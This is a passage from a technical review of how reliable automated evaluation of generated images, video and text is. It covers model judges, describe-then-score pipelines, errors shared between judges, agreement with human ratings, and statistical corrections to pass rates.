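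| Comparison | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 54% | 0.30 |
| One model with another | 74% | 0.55 |
| Best single model with the human majority | 50% | 0.30 |
| Majority of models with the human majority | 38% | 0.15 |

The models agreed with each other much more than with people, and their majority vote did worse than the best single model. Most disagreements between the models and people concerned ties. The human majority judged 30 of the 60 pairs to be about the same, while the model majority did so for only 5. When people chose an image, the models chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The models seem to have shared a lower threshold than people for calling a difference real, rather than a reversed understanding of the values.

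The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 60 pairs and agreement among the people was modest. The result also depends on the question. When Lyu and colleagues asked whether an image showed any evidence of a value, their automated procedure reached a kappa of 0.65 with human reviewers. This test used parallel judges that saw the images directly.

#### Two kinds of judge with the same errors

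In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested with text whether judges built in different ways fail on different items. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language model judges on data that people had rated. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation.

The sample was the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident on each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0 percent. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3 percent, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and correct label. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

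On all seven sets, the judges also agreed with each other more than with the human labels. One possible reason is that they all received the same incomplete instructions. The people who rated learners' essays put 36.3 percent of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, while neither Jev nor any of the language models put more than 4.2 percent there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Such an omission can lead judges to make the same errors even if their training differs, and changing the model won't help. Disagreement among raters could also account for some of the repeated errors, since most of Jev's confident mistakes were on items where the raters had split.

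Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding a second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends the uncertain cases to a language model. When that model came from the cheaper tier, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with a confidence threshold chosen using the correct answers. However, it often cut costs by more than half.

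### Detecting shared error without labels

Disagreement between judges reveals that at least one is wrong, but agreement may mean that all are right or that all share an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the expected disagreement among *J* judges, measured as the average squared distance from their mean score, as

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

where σ² is the variance of each judge's error and ρ the correlation between errors. Take four judges whose errors have a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the expected disagreement is 0.75 and the panel's average score has an error variance of 0.25. If the correlation is 0.8, disagreement falls to 0.15, but the error variance rises to 0.85. The second panel looks five times as harmonious and is much less accurate. The paper proves that the scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all the judges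 without an outside reference or further assumptions.

*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) estimates shared error by assuming that a single common factor links the judges. According to the paper, judges with the same base model, prompt template or tuning history probably share more than one factor, which makes the estimate wrong.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show how to prove that some shared errors exist. They give two models a pair of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, even if nobody knows which one that is. The fraction of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on the models' shared error.

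The method can't detect what Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as if both were right. The more consistent a model is, the more of its errors take this form, so the method finds the fewest errors in the models that an evaluator would most want to use. On three datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the method could prove only 2 to 11 percent false.

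Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' activations to find the false claims among those that both models accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on but about 0.65 on new datasets.

These experiments used fixed claims and parallel readers, but evaluators could adapt the check to a describe-then-score pipeline by scoring one caption against two opposite requests, such as one for a cup to the left of the plate and one for a cup to the right. If both pass, at least one verdict is wrong. But if the captioner has reversed the sides, the scorer will accept the wrong request and reject the correct one, so the check will miss the error.

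### Mixing model families

Choosing models from different companies lowers the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using two kinds of probe to read a verdict from each model's activations. The last two columns give the share of false claims that both models accepted.

| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Both accept, same family | Both accept, different families |
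|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The correlation fell with both probes, but the share of false claims that slipped past both models hardly changed. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With both rates at 20 percent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering both rates to 15 percent while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 6.8 percent. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than a less related one. Individual pairs varied from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the family name is a weak predictor for any particular pair.

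In the nine-judge panel, drawing judges from different model families also did little to reduce shared errors. The error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

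Mixing model families is better supported as a defence against favouritism. Koyama and colleagues used fitted weights to combine scores from several judges, which reduced the preference for particular captioners and maintained agreement with human ratings. An evaluator should therefore avoid judging a model's captions with the same model or a close relative, but should not assume that a judge from another company is independent.

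### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures shared error between a describer and a scorer that reads only the description. *CapProbe* comes closest because it combines captioners and text-only readers from different families. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Qwen3.7-Plus by 5.7 and 4.7 points with the two Qwen readers and by 3.9 points with the Llama reader. If Qwen readers favoured Qwen captions, Gemini's lead should have been smaller with the Qwen readers.

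This result shows no sign of favouritism within the family, but it is only weak evidence against shared error. The readers differ in how often they guess, which can widen or narrow the gaps, and multiple-choice questions leave little room for stylistic preference to affect the answers. The comparison also uses average scores, which don't show whether a reader accepted a caption's mistakes more readily than it should have.

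A direct measurement would need captions that people have marked as right or wrong on the detail being scored. If the two models' errors are independent, as the product rule assumes, the scorer should misread right and wrong captions equally often. If it instead misreads wrong captions less often, and the gap is larger when the scorer comes from the captioner's family, the two models share errors in the way that harms a chain.

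## How closely the scores match human ratings

How closely automated scores agree with human ratings depends on how researchers measure agreement. They may compare scores for individual images, choices between two images, or rankings of whole systems. The same metric can look poor by the first measure and perfect by the last. People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any metric can match their ratings.

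### One metric, four results

Suppose people accept 80 of 100 images from generator A and 60 of 100 from generator B. A metric that passes 70 percent of the images people accept and fails 70 percent of those they reject will pass about 62 of A's images and 54 of B's. It ranks the generators in the same order as people do, but disagrees with their ratings on 60 of the 200 images.

The same metric has a correlation of only 0.37 with the human verdicts. When it compares an accepted image with a rejected one, it rates the accepted image higher 49 percent of the time, rates the rejected one higher 9 percent of the time, and gives both the same verdict 42 percent of the time. A researcher who leaves out those ties can report a pairwise accuracy of 84 percent.

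Ranking systems correctly is easier than scoring single images correctly, because averaging over many images cancels errors that have no consistent direction. Errors that favour one system can still reverse the ranking. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two generators, but discarding bad images requires scores that agree with human ratings on individual images.

### The limit set by human disagreement

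If two raters' scores correlate at *r*, and each score is a shared judgment plus independent error of the same size, then a metric that captured the shared judgment perfectly would correlate with the average of *n* raters at

$$\sqrt{\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

If the correlation between any two raters is *r* = 0.5, a perfect metric would have a correlation of 0.71 with one rater and 0.87 with the average of three. Results from studies with different numbers of raters are therefore hard to compare.

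Many studies report agreement among people as Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows any number of raters and several kinds of rating scale. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It isn't a direct upper limit for a rank correlation, because the two measures are on different scales.

### Scores computed from descriptions

Most direct evidence on describe-then-score pipelines for images dates from 2023. *LLMScore* (Lu, Yang et al., 2023) tested one on 2,400 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E 2. A captioner described the whole image, and a second model described and located the objects in it. GPT-4 merged these texts into one description and scored how well it matched the prompt. Two people rated each image, and their agreement (α) was 0.62.

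Kendall's τ between the pipeline's scores and the human ratings of overall match ranged from 0.22 to 0.56 across the sets of prompts. The pipeline beat the direct CLIP score on every set, with the widest gap on prompts that combine two objects with different colours, such as "a red car and a white sheep". On those prompts, its τ was about 0.5 and CLIP's was between 0 and 0.17.

Most of the pipeline's advantage over simpler text comparisons came from the scorer. With descriptions written by GPT-4, the average τ was 0.28 with GPT-4 as the scorer, 0.11 with the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the description and the prompt, and 0.03 with METEOR, a measure based on matching words. Using CLIP or METEOR to compare plain captions with the prompt also did worse than GPT-4 scoring, and replacing the captions with GPT-4's more detailed descriptions helped little.

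The average of 0.28 covers the published results for only two of the paper's four general prompt sets, although the paper presents its averages as covering all four. The average across all four is 0.37. The comparison between scorers still holds if every scorer's average covers the same sets.

#### More subjects in the prompt

*Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* found that caption-to-prompt similarity matched human ratings less closely as prompts named more subjects, based on 4,160 prompts and 24,960 human ratings from 1 to 5. Agreement declined less for the paper's own method, which splits the prompt into statements such as "there is a cat" and has a model check each one against the image.

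Such a decline is plausible for a single cosine, because a caption that omits one of two subjects misses half of the requested content, while one that omits one of five still matches most of the text. The paper shows the correlations only in a chart, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The number of ratings works out to six per prompt, and the paper compares six generation methods, so each image probably had only one rating, which would leave no way to measure how far people agreed.

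#### A favourable result for 3D scenes

The pipeline that He and colleagues built for 3D scenes did much better. They compared its scores with 1,260 expert scores for scenes from seven generation methods. The table gives Spearman's ρ with the experts' scores for how well a scene matches its prompt and for its visual quality.

| Method | Match with prompt | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Captions of 12 views, scored by GPT-4 | 0.780 | 0.593 |
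| Captions of 12 views, scored by shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.567 | 0.407 |
| CLIP on one view, without captions | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| CLIP on 161 views, without captions | 0.745 | 0.749 |
| ImageReward on 161 views, without captions | 0.722 | 0.784 |

In rating how well an output matches the prompt, the captioned pipeline agreed with human ratings more closely than CLIP did, by 0.14 when CLIP had a single view but by only 0.035 when it had many. Much of the pipeline's apparent advantage over the usual single-view score may therefore come from using more views of the scene. When ROUGE-L scored the captions, the pipeline did worse than even single-view CLIP.

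The captioned pipeline was much weaker on visual quality, where ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, led by 0.19. A caption such as "a rubber duck on a table" doesn't mention blurred edges or a second face on the back of the duck's head.

The correlations may also be high because many of the scenes were easy to score. The test combined seven methods with prompts at three levels of difficulty, so it probably included many obvious successes and failures. Agreement with human ratings is likely to be lower when a developer compares two similar methods on similar prompts.

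#### The verdict on generated video

Qi, Shi and colleagues (2025) say in *T2VEval* that comparing video captions with prompts is unreliable. They didn't test the method themselves, and the earlier work they cite provides little support for such a firm claim.

In *Measuring the Quality of Text-to-Video Model Outputs* (2023), Chivileva, Lynch and colleagues collected ratings from 24 people on 1,005 videos by five models. Their metric captions the frames with BLIP-2, measures the captions' similarity to the prompt, and combines the result with a separate score for how natural the video looks. They compared only how the metric and the human ratings ranked the five models, and did not report a correlation for single videos.

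The metric's ranking mostly matched the human one, but it placed the model Tune-a-Video too high. Chivileva and colleagues attribute this to the naturalness score rather than the captions, because the score's training data included too few of that model's cartoon-like videos. The human ranking was also uncertain, because people rated three of the five models, including Tune-a-Video, about the same. The researchers conclude that automatic metrics are a good proxy for human assessment but can't yet replace it.

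There are still reasons to distrust the method. In one example, "A hot air balloon in the sky" and "Balloon full of water exploding in extreme slow motion" have a combined similarity of 0.65 out of 1, so a video of the wrong kind of balloon could easily score well.

Qi and colleagues tested metrics that do not use captions. On their 1,783 videos, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.05 for the average CLIP score of the frames and 0.17 for the corresponding BLIP score. Their own model reached 0.71, but it had been trained on human ratings of such videos. On a second dataset of 10,000 videos, the correlation for CLIP was 0.10. Raters of that dataset gave a single rating for both visual quality and match with the prompt, so a score that measures only the match could not have agreed with them fully.

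More recent evidence on complete pipelines comes mainly from sound and speech. In 2026 audio experiments by Kuan and colleagues, for example, ratings based on captions matched human ratings less closely than the best direct score did.

### Direct metrics on knowledge and plausibility

Newer studies of images mostly test metrics that receive the image itself. They show how far a popular metric's scores can be from the human judgments an evaluator wants, but not how much information is lost when a model scores a description instead of the image.

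Two established metrics recur in these studies. CLIPScore is the direct CLIP score described earlier, and VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

#### Facts the prompt implies

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether images correctly show facts that the prompt only implies. For example, a picture of a convex lens focusing parallel light rays has to obey the laws of optics. People answered a checklist of questions about the necessary details in each of 480 images, and the share of questions an image passed was its reference score. The table gives Kendall's τ between the automated scores and these reference scores.

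| Method | Natural science | Formal science | Human civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.07 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| VQAScore | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the checklist | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The setup of the comparison strongly favours the last method, because Gemini answered the same questions as the people and received background facts, while the other two metrics received only the prompt and the image. The result supports giving a judge specific questions and the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show that Gemini would find the same errors without them.

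Gemini gave the same answer as people to 94.5 percent of the individual questions and detected 80 percent of the failures that people had marked on them. Agreement on whole images, which pass only if they pass every required question, was lower, at 88.1 percent.

These figures may be slightly high, because Yu and colleagues used half of the 480 cases to refine the judge's prompt. When they repeated the evaluation with the same model and settings, agreement on questions fell to 91.7 percent. The rerun also changed the order of 4 of the 45 pairs among ten generators, although the top two stayed in place. The human answers were fairly consistent, with an α of 0.77 among five people who labelled 288 of the questions.

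#### Physical plausibility

An image can match its prompt and still show something impossible, such as a cat merging with a shoe. In *TerraVis*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected three human ratings of plausibility for each of about 4,500 images, which five generators produced from COCO-T2I and GenAI-Bench prompts.

On GenAI-Bench, VQAScore had a Spearman correlation of only 0.12 with human ratings of plausibility. CLIPScore's correlation was negative for four of the five generators, between −0.15 and −0.26. Neither metric was designed to measure plausibility, so these results don't show that they fail at their intended task. The negative correlations may arise because an image that includes everything in a complicated prompt has more places where something can go wrong. A developer who uses such scores as a general measure of quality could therefore prefer less plausible images.

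A capable judge also did badly when the question was too general. Fu and colleagues asked a model to rate each image's consistency with the real world from 1 to 5. It gave nearly all of them high scores, and the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. When a single prompt described 18 types of error, the correlation on COCO-T2I was 0.28. TerraVis, which checks for each type separately and then judges how serious each error is, reached 0.44 on COCO-T2I and 0.43 on GenAI-Bench.

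Some of the remaining disagreement came from the human raters. TerraVis correctly reported garbled text in an open book, but two of the three raters gave that image full marks. In another case, TerraVis reported no problems with a picture of children, but all three raters had given it the lowest score because the children's hands and arms were distorted.

#### Good rankings from weak scores

The same data show that a ranking of a few systems is weak evidence of how closely single scores match human ratings. On GenAI-Bench, TerraVis put the five generators in the same order as people did. On COCO-T2I, its scores for single images correlated with human ratings almost as they had on GenAI-Bench, but it ranked Nano Banana Pro third, while people ranked that generator first. People had rated only about 100 images per generator on COCO-T2I, compared with about 800 on GenAI-Bench, so chance had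 more influence on the order.

On GenAI-Bench, CLIPScore's ranking of five generators matched the human ranking in the top two places and in the order of 8 of the 10 pairs, even though its correlations with human ratings on single images were mostly negative. On COCO-T2I, the generator with the highest CLIPScore was the one people ranked last. A random ranking of five systems matches the human order on at least 8 of 10 pairs about 12 percent of the time, so one good ranking of five systems is weak evidence that a metric works.

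### Direct judges compared with individual people

*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with human raters on images from 14 generators and editing systems. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, rated each image on the same four criteria. The paper compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, then compared the judge's ratings with averages of two people's in the same way. The table gives Spearman's ρ for these comparisons.

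| Criterion | One person with two others | Judge with two people |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Coherence of the content | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Visual defects | 0.64 | 0.59 |

On three criteria, the judge agreed with people slightly more closely than another person did. This suggests that the judge could replace one rater on those criteria. It doesn't mean the judge is more accurate than a panel, because averaging several people's scores reduces the effect of individual preferences and mistakes.

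The exception was visual defects, for which the judge's scores were 0.06 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. A short caption would probably omit these details, so a describe-then-score pipeline is unlikely to correct the weakness.

The judge's agreement with people differed greatly between generators, which the overall figures don't show. For images made from text alone, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings was 0.79 for SDXL, an older model, but only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, the best one. The human raters also agreed less with each other on GPT-Image-1's images, with an α of 0.52 compared with 0.75 for SDXL. GPT-Image-1's images had an average human rating of 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.64 and 0.25 for SDXL. When nearly every image is good, the differences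 between them are small, so the images are hard for both people and models to rank. Agreement measured on weak generators can therefore overstate how well a judge will work on strong ones.

### Ranking answers and assigning scores

A judge can rank answers in the same order as people do and still pass answers that people would fail, because a ranking doesn't depend on how high the scores are. For example, if the pass mark is 3, and people rate three answers 1, 2 and 3 while the judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, the judge passes all three answers and people pass only the third.

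In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared model and human scores for 5,717 answers to questions about images. One person had scored each answer from 1 to 5. Three model judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the image, the question and the answer. They matched the human score exactly 32 to 34 percent of the time and came within one point 70 to 76 percent of the time.

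The human scores were mostly high, so a rule that gives every answer a 4 would match them exactly 31 percent of the time and come within one point 76 percent of the time. Its average error would be 1.03 points, compared with 1.00 to 1.12 for the judges. The judges therefore predicted the exact human score hardly better than this rule. Unlike the rule's constant score, the judges' scores did contain information about the order of the human scores, since their Pearson correlations with the human scores were 0.30 to 0.46.

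Kumar and colleagues also calculated how uncertain each score was. They used half of the human ratings to convert the probabilities that a judge assigned to the scores 1 to 5 into intervals that should contain the human score 90 percent of the time. The intervals were about 3 points wide on average, on a scale that spans 4 points.

Their main example is a set of questions about charts. One judge, LLaVA-Critic, had its highest correlation on this task, 0.51, but its intervals were still 3.1 points wide. They describe this as a separation between ranking and scoring. The two results are less contradictory than they appear, because even the best linear prediction from a score with correlation *r* leaves a typical error of

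$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

times the spread of the human scores. For *r* = 0.51, this is 0.86, so the judge's score reduces the error by only 14 percent compared with always predicting the average. The judge ranks chart answers moderately well, not reliably, and that is compatible with very uncertain scores.

The same judge did far better on 8,726 image captions, with a correlation of 0.91, exact agreement of 81 percent and intervals only 0.7 points wide. The captions had averaged scores from several people, while the other answers had a single rater. But the tasks also differed, so the improvement could be due to better labels, an easier task or both. Better labels also didn't guarantee a close match, since Phi-4, a larger model, had a correlation of only 0.13 on the captions.

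All three judges scored bad answers too high and excellent answers too low. Answers that the human rater scored 1 received 0.9 to 2.0 points too many on average, and those scored 5 received 0.7 to 1.0 points too few. Only one person rated each answer, so rater error could explain part of this. If an unusually strict person gives a mediocre answer a 1, a judge that correctly scores it as mediocre appears to have scored it too high.

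### Results for pipelines and direct scoring

The table separates complete describe-then-score pipelines from methods that receive the original image. A dash means a study's main results include no measure of agreement among people. The rows use different tasks and measures, so readers can't use the numbers to rank methods across studies.

| Task and study | Method | Agreement among people | Measure | Result |
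|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Describe-then-score** | | | | |
| Images, Lu, Yang and colleagues | Description, then GPT-4 | α = 0.62 | Kendall's τ | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| Images, Lu, Yang and colleagues | Description, then CLIP text similarity | α = 0.62 | Kendall's τ | 0.11 |
| 3D scenes, He and colleagues | Captions, then GPT-4 | – | Spearman's ρ | 0.78 |
| Video, Chivileva and colleagues | Caption similarity plus naturalness | – | Ranks of five models | Mostly the same |
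| **Direct scoring** | | | | |
| Implied facts, Yu and colleagues | CLIPScore | α = 0.77 | Kendall's τ | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Implied facts, Yu and colleagues | Judge with checklist | α = 0.77 | Kendall's τ | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Plausibility, Fu and colleagues | VQAScore | – | Spearman's ρ | 0.12 and 0.26 |
| Plausibility, Fu and colleagues | TerraVis | – | Spearman's ρ | 0.43 and 0.44 |
| Relevance to prompt, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues | Model judge | ρ = 0.67 | Spearman's ρ | 0.70 |
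| Visual defects, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues | Model judge | ρ = 0.64 | Spearman's ρ | 0.59 |
| Answers about images, Kumar and colleagues | Three model judges | One rater | Exact agreement | 32% to 34% |

All the describe-then-score rows come from 2023, when captioners and language models were much weaker, while most of the direct results are from 2026. The table therefore can't show whether a describe-then-score pipeline built from current models would match human ratings better or worse than a current direct judge. That comparison requires both methods to score the same recent images, with several people rating each image.

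## Validation and correction in practice

Evaluators often publish automatic scores with little evidence that people would agree. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies, published between 2023 and early 2026, that used a language model as a judge. Thirteen of the studies involved no human evaluators. The other 36 had a median of three, and only five had 20 or more.

Most studies also left known weaknesses of model judges untested. Thirty-six of the 49 reported no test for bias, only two tested whether the judge favoured its own outputs, and none tested whether its scores stayed stable over time. About 40 percent did not publish their prompts, so other researchers can't repeat the evaluation exactly.

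The review covers medicine, where the evaluated output is usually already text. A describe-then-score pipeline adds another model that can fail, so it needs more checking. The number of evaluators is only a rough guide to quality, since three specialists who label 500 outputs provide better evidence than 20 people who each look at five.

### Three benchmarks

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, measured how often models answer questions about images they were never shown, an error known as a mirage. They paired each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) or an unrelated image. A language model judged each answer using a caption of at most 12 words that described what the tested model was shown. The judge depends on this caption in the same way as it would depend on a description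 of the model's output.

Ahmed and colleagues count 1,063 of their 14,589 machine-written captions as human-verified. One author reviewed 300 of them, and the rest belong to exact copies of the same images. Counting the copies is reasonable because a caption that fits an image also fits its copy, but the evidence about the captioner's accuracy comes from only 300 captions and one reviewer.

Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) checked their scores more thoroughly in *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, which tests models that describe how a person speaks. The judges compare each caption with stored data about the speaker's gender, accent, pitch, speed and emotion, and never hear the recording.

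Chandra and colleagues first planted errors in 434 captions. Correct captions averaged about 9.5 out of 10. Captions with false claims in cautious wording, such as "may suggest", scored 7.5 points lower, and captions taken from a different speaker scored 6.4 points lower. However, a separate score for invented content did not consistently detect the cautious false claims. This test used one judge and a single run. The main results used a panel of three judges, whose rankings of the systems correlated with each other at 0.86 or higher.

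Thirteen people listened to recordings and chose the better of two captions for each. The panel agreed with the majority of listeners on 85.9 percent of 99 pairs. Agreement was 93.3 percent where the panel's scores differed most and 73.3 percent where they were nearly tied, but each figure comes from only 15 pairs. Two listeners agreed with each other 67.3 percent of the time, so one listener's choice would have been a poor standard.

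The listening test is the strongest of the three checks because the listeners never saw the stored data. If the data wrongly list a bored speaker as awed, every judge on the panel will repeat the mistake. The test covered only the score for how well a caption matches the data. Listeners chose between two captions, so their choices can't show whether a score of 7 is too high.

*Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) reported scores before its human validation was complete. The paper introduces SciDraw-Bench, a test of scientific diagrams, and reports a pilot on 8 of its 32 tasks. The best system scored 0.91 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.64 and 0.57. Chen describes the human ratings as ongoing and meanwhile reports the agreement between two model judges, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.63 on 46 images.

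Those correlations cover only the scores that judges assigned directly from the images. The score for text in the diagrams comes from a describe-then-score pipeline, in which a vision-language model transcribes the labels and a program compares them with the required ones. The paper reports no check of the transcripts, even though the model could correct misspelled labels while transcribing them, as speech recognisers sometimes correct mispronounced words.

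The comparison is also lenient. The program accepts a label if less than 30 percent of its characters are wrong. One generator wrote "mTERC1" for the protein complex mTORC1, which is one wrong character in six. If this were a diagram's only required label, the diagram would score 0.95 for text.

### Stage audits and end-to-end validation

A stage audit compares one stage's results with human labels for that stage, for example by checking whether each caption is true and mentions the relevant details. End-to-end validation compares the pipeline's final scores with human judgments of the original outputs. A pipeline can do well on one check and badly on the other.

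Ahmed and colleagues tested how much the captions affected the judge's verdicts by giving it the images instead. The effect was small, with the verdict unchanged for 97.9 percent of 12,000 answers from four versions of one model. Agreement was still 96.9 percent after excluding the third of answers for which the image was black and the caption was a fixed phrase.

For end-to-end validation, two people labelled 420 answers without knowing the judge's verdicts, and a third person settled their disagreements. After weighting the sample to represent the full set, the mirage rate was 39.0 percent by the judge's verdicts and 24.6 percent by the human labels. The judge flagged about 96 percent of the mirages that people found, but only 60 percent of its mirage verdicts matched the human labels.

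The captions can't explain the 14-point gap, because replacing them with images changed the mirage rate by less than one point. Part of the gap arose because the judge's rules count unreadable answers as mirages, while the main human count does not. When Ahmed and colleagues counted them as mirages in the human labels too, kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.84. Pipelines and annotators need the same rules for such cases before anyone compares their verdicts.

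A developer needs to audit each stage to decide what to repair, and to validate the whole pipeline to decide whether to trust the final score. The pipeline can still be unreliable when each stage does well on its own, because the two models can share errors. A good end-to-end result doesn't show which stage is responsible, and it no longer applies once the developer replaces either model.

#### Validating a scorer on the wrong descriptions

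A scorer that works well on human-written descriptions may work badly on machine-written ones. Suppose human-written captions always state correctly which side the cup is on. Using these captions, a scorer passes 95 percent of good images and fails 95 percent of bad ones, so its discrimination is 0.90.

The developer then switches to a captioner that omits the position from 40 percent of captions and states it correctly in the rest. If the scorer passes every caption that omits the position, the pipeline passes 97 percent of good images but also 43 percent of bad ones, so its discrimination is now 0.54. The scorer hasn't changed, but the developer's test with human-written captions didn't cover omissions.

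### Crossing human and machine stages

An evaluator can find the source of the errors by having both people and models perform each stage on the same outputs. A separate group of people judges the original outputs to provide the correct verdicts. The table shows invented results for such an experiment.

| Who describes the output | Who scores the description | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 0.90 |
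| Person | Model | 0.80 |
| Model | Person | 0.60 |
| Model | Model | 0.45 |

Even with people at both stages, discrimination is below 1, because a description of limited length loses some detail and people make mistakes. Replacing the human scorer with a model lowers discrimination by 0.10, while replacing the human describer lowers it by 0.30, so the developer should work on the describer first.

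The table also allows a rough test for shared errors. If the stages erred independently, the product rule would give 0.60 × 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.53, for the fully automatic pipeline. The actual figure is 0.45, which suggests that the model scorer does worse with machine-written descriptions than with human-written ones. It may share the describer's biases, or it may handle omissions badly.

The experiment works only if different people write the descriptions, score them and judge the originals, because someone who has seen a picture can fill gaps in its description from memory. The human describers should also receive the same instructions and word limit as the model. Otherwise, a difference in length could look like a difference in skill.

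Evaluators should report results separately for each important type of fault, which requires a fairly large sample. A specificity of 0.80 estimated from 50 bad outputs of one type has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Having a model score the original outputs directly is also useful for checking whether the description step helps.

None of the studies in the previous sections fills all four rows of the table. Ahmed and colleagues come close, since they tested the judge with captions and with images and had people judge the originals. They did not have people judge the answers from the captions alone, which would have shown how much a careful reader could learn from a 12-word caption.

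### Correcting a pass rate

Evaluators who know how often a pipeline errs in each direction can use the Rogan–Gladen correction to adjust the pipeline's average score. The correction comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Let *p* be the true share of good outputs, *q* the share that the pipeline passes, *s* its sensitivity and *c* its specificity. As shown earlier, these are related by

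$$q = p\,(s+c-1) + (1-c)$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p=\frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

The true rate equals the observed rate plus specificity minus one, all divided by discrimination. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, system A had an observed pass rate of 59 percent, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so its true rate is (0.59 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 0.70. System B had an observed rate of 67 percent, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, so its true rate is 0.52 ÷ 0.80 = 0.65. The correction restores the true ranking, with A ahead of B.

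The correction also magnifies chance variation in the observed rate. Dividing by the discrimination multiplies the sampling variance by one over the discrimination squared. For the two-stage chain with a discrimination of 0.64, the variance grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.64², or about 2.4. With 1,000 outputs and an observed rate of 62.8 percent, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

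#### Uncertainty in the error rates

Those figures assume that the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them from human labels. If the pipeline scores *N* outputs, and people separately label *n*₁ good outputs and *n*₂ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N}+\frac{p^2s(1-s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2c(1-c)}{n_2}\right]$$

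Suppose the pipeline scores 10,000 outputs from system A, and people label a random sample of 100, of which 70 are good and 30 are bad. The standard error of the corrected rate is 5.4 points. If the pipeline's error rates were known exactly, it would be 0.7 points, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the small human sample.

The evaluator could also ignore the pipeline and report the share of those 100 outputs that people accepted. That estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points, so in this case the correction is less precise than the human labels alone. The correction is more useful when many labels exist for comparable outputs. It also helps when the labelled sample is chosen to have equal numbers of good and bad outputs, because its pass rate then doesn't show what share of all outputs is good.

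### Separate error rates for each system

An evaluator might pool the labeled samples from several systems to reduce the number of labels needed. For systems A and B together, sensitivity and specificity are both about 0.87. Correcting both scores with these pooled figures gives 62 percent for A and 73 percent for B. The correction widens B's false lead from 8 points to 11 and makes the result look more trustworthy.

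The human labels that Ahmed and colleagues collected for five versions of one model show how badly this can fail. One kind of training taught the model to match questions with the right images, and another taught it to decline when the image was black or wrong. The last column shows the results of applying the same correction to all five versions, using the judge's overall sensitivity to mirages (0.957) and the specificity calculated from the published figures (about 0.795).

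| Version | Mirage rate, judge | Mirage rate, people | Judge's rate after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8% | 39.4% | 32% |
| Matching only | 69.7% | 34.8% | 65% |
| Declining only | 15.5% | 14.8% | −7% |
| Matching, then declining | 13.9% | 11.8% | −9% |
| Declining, then matching | 51.4% | 22.4% | 41% |

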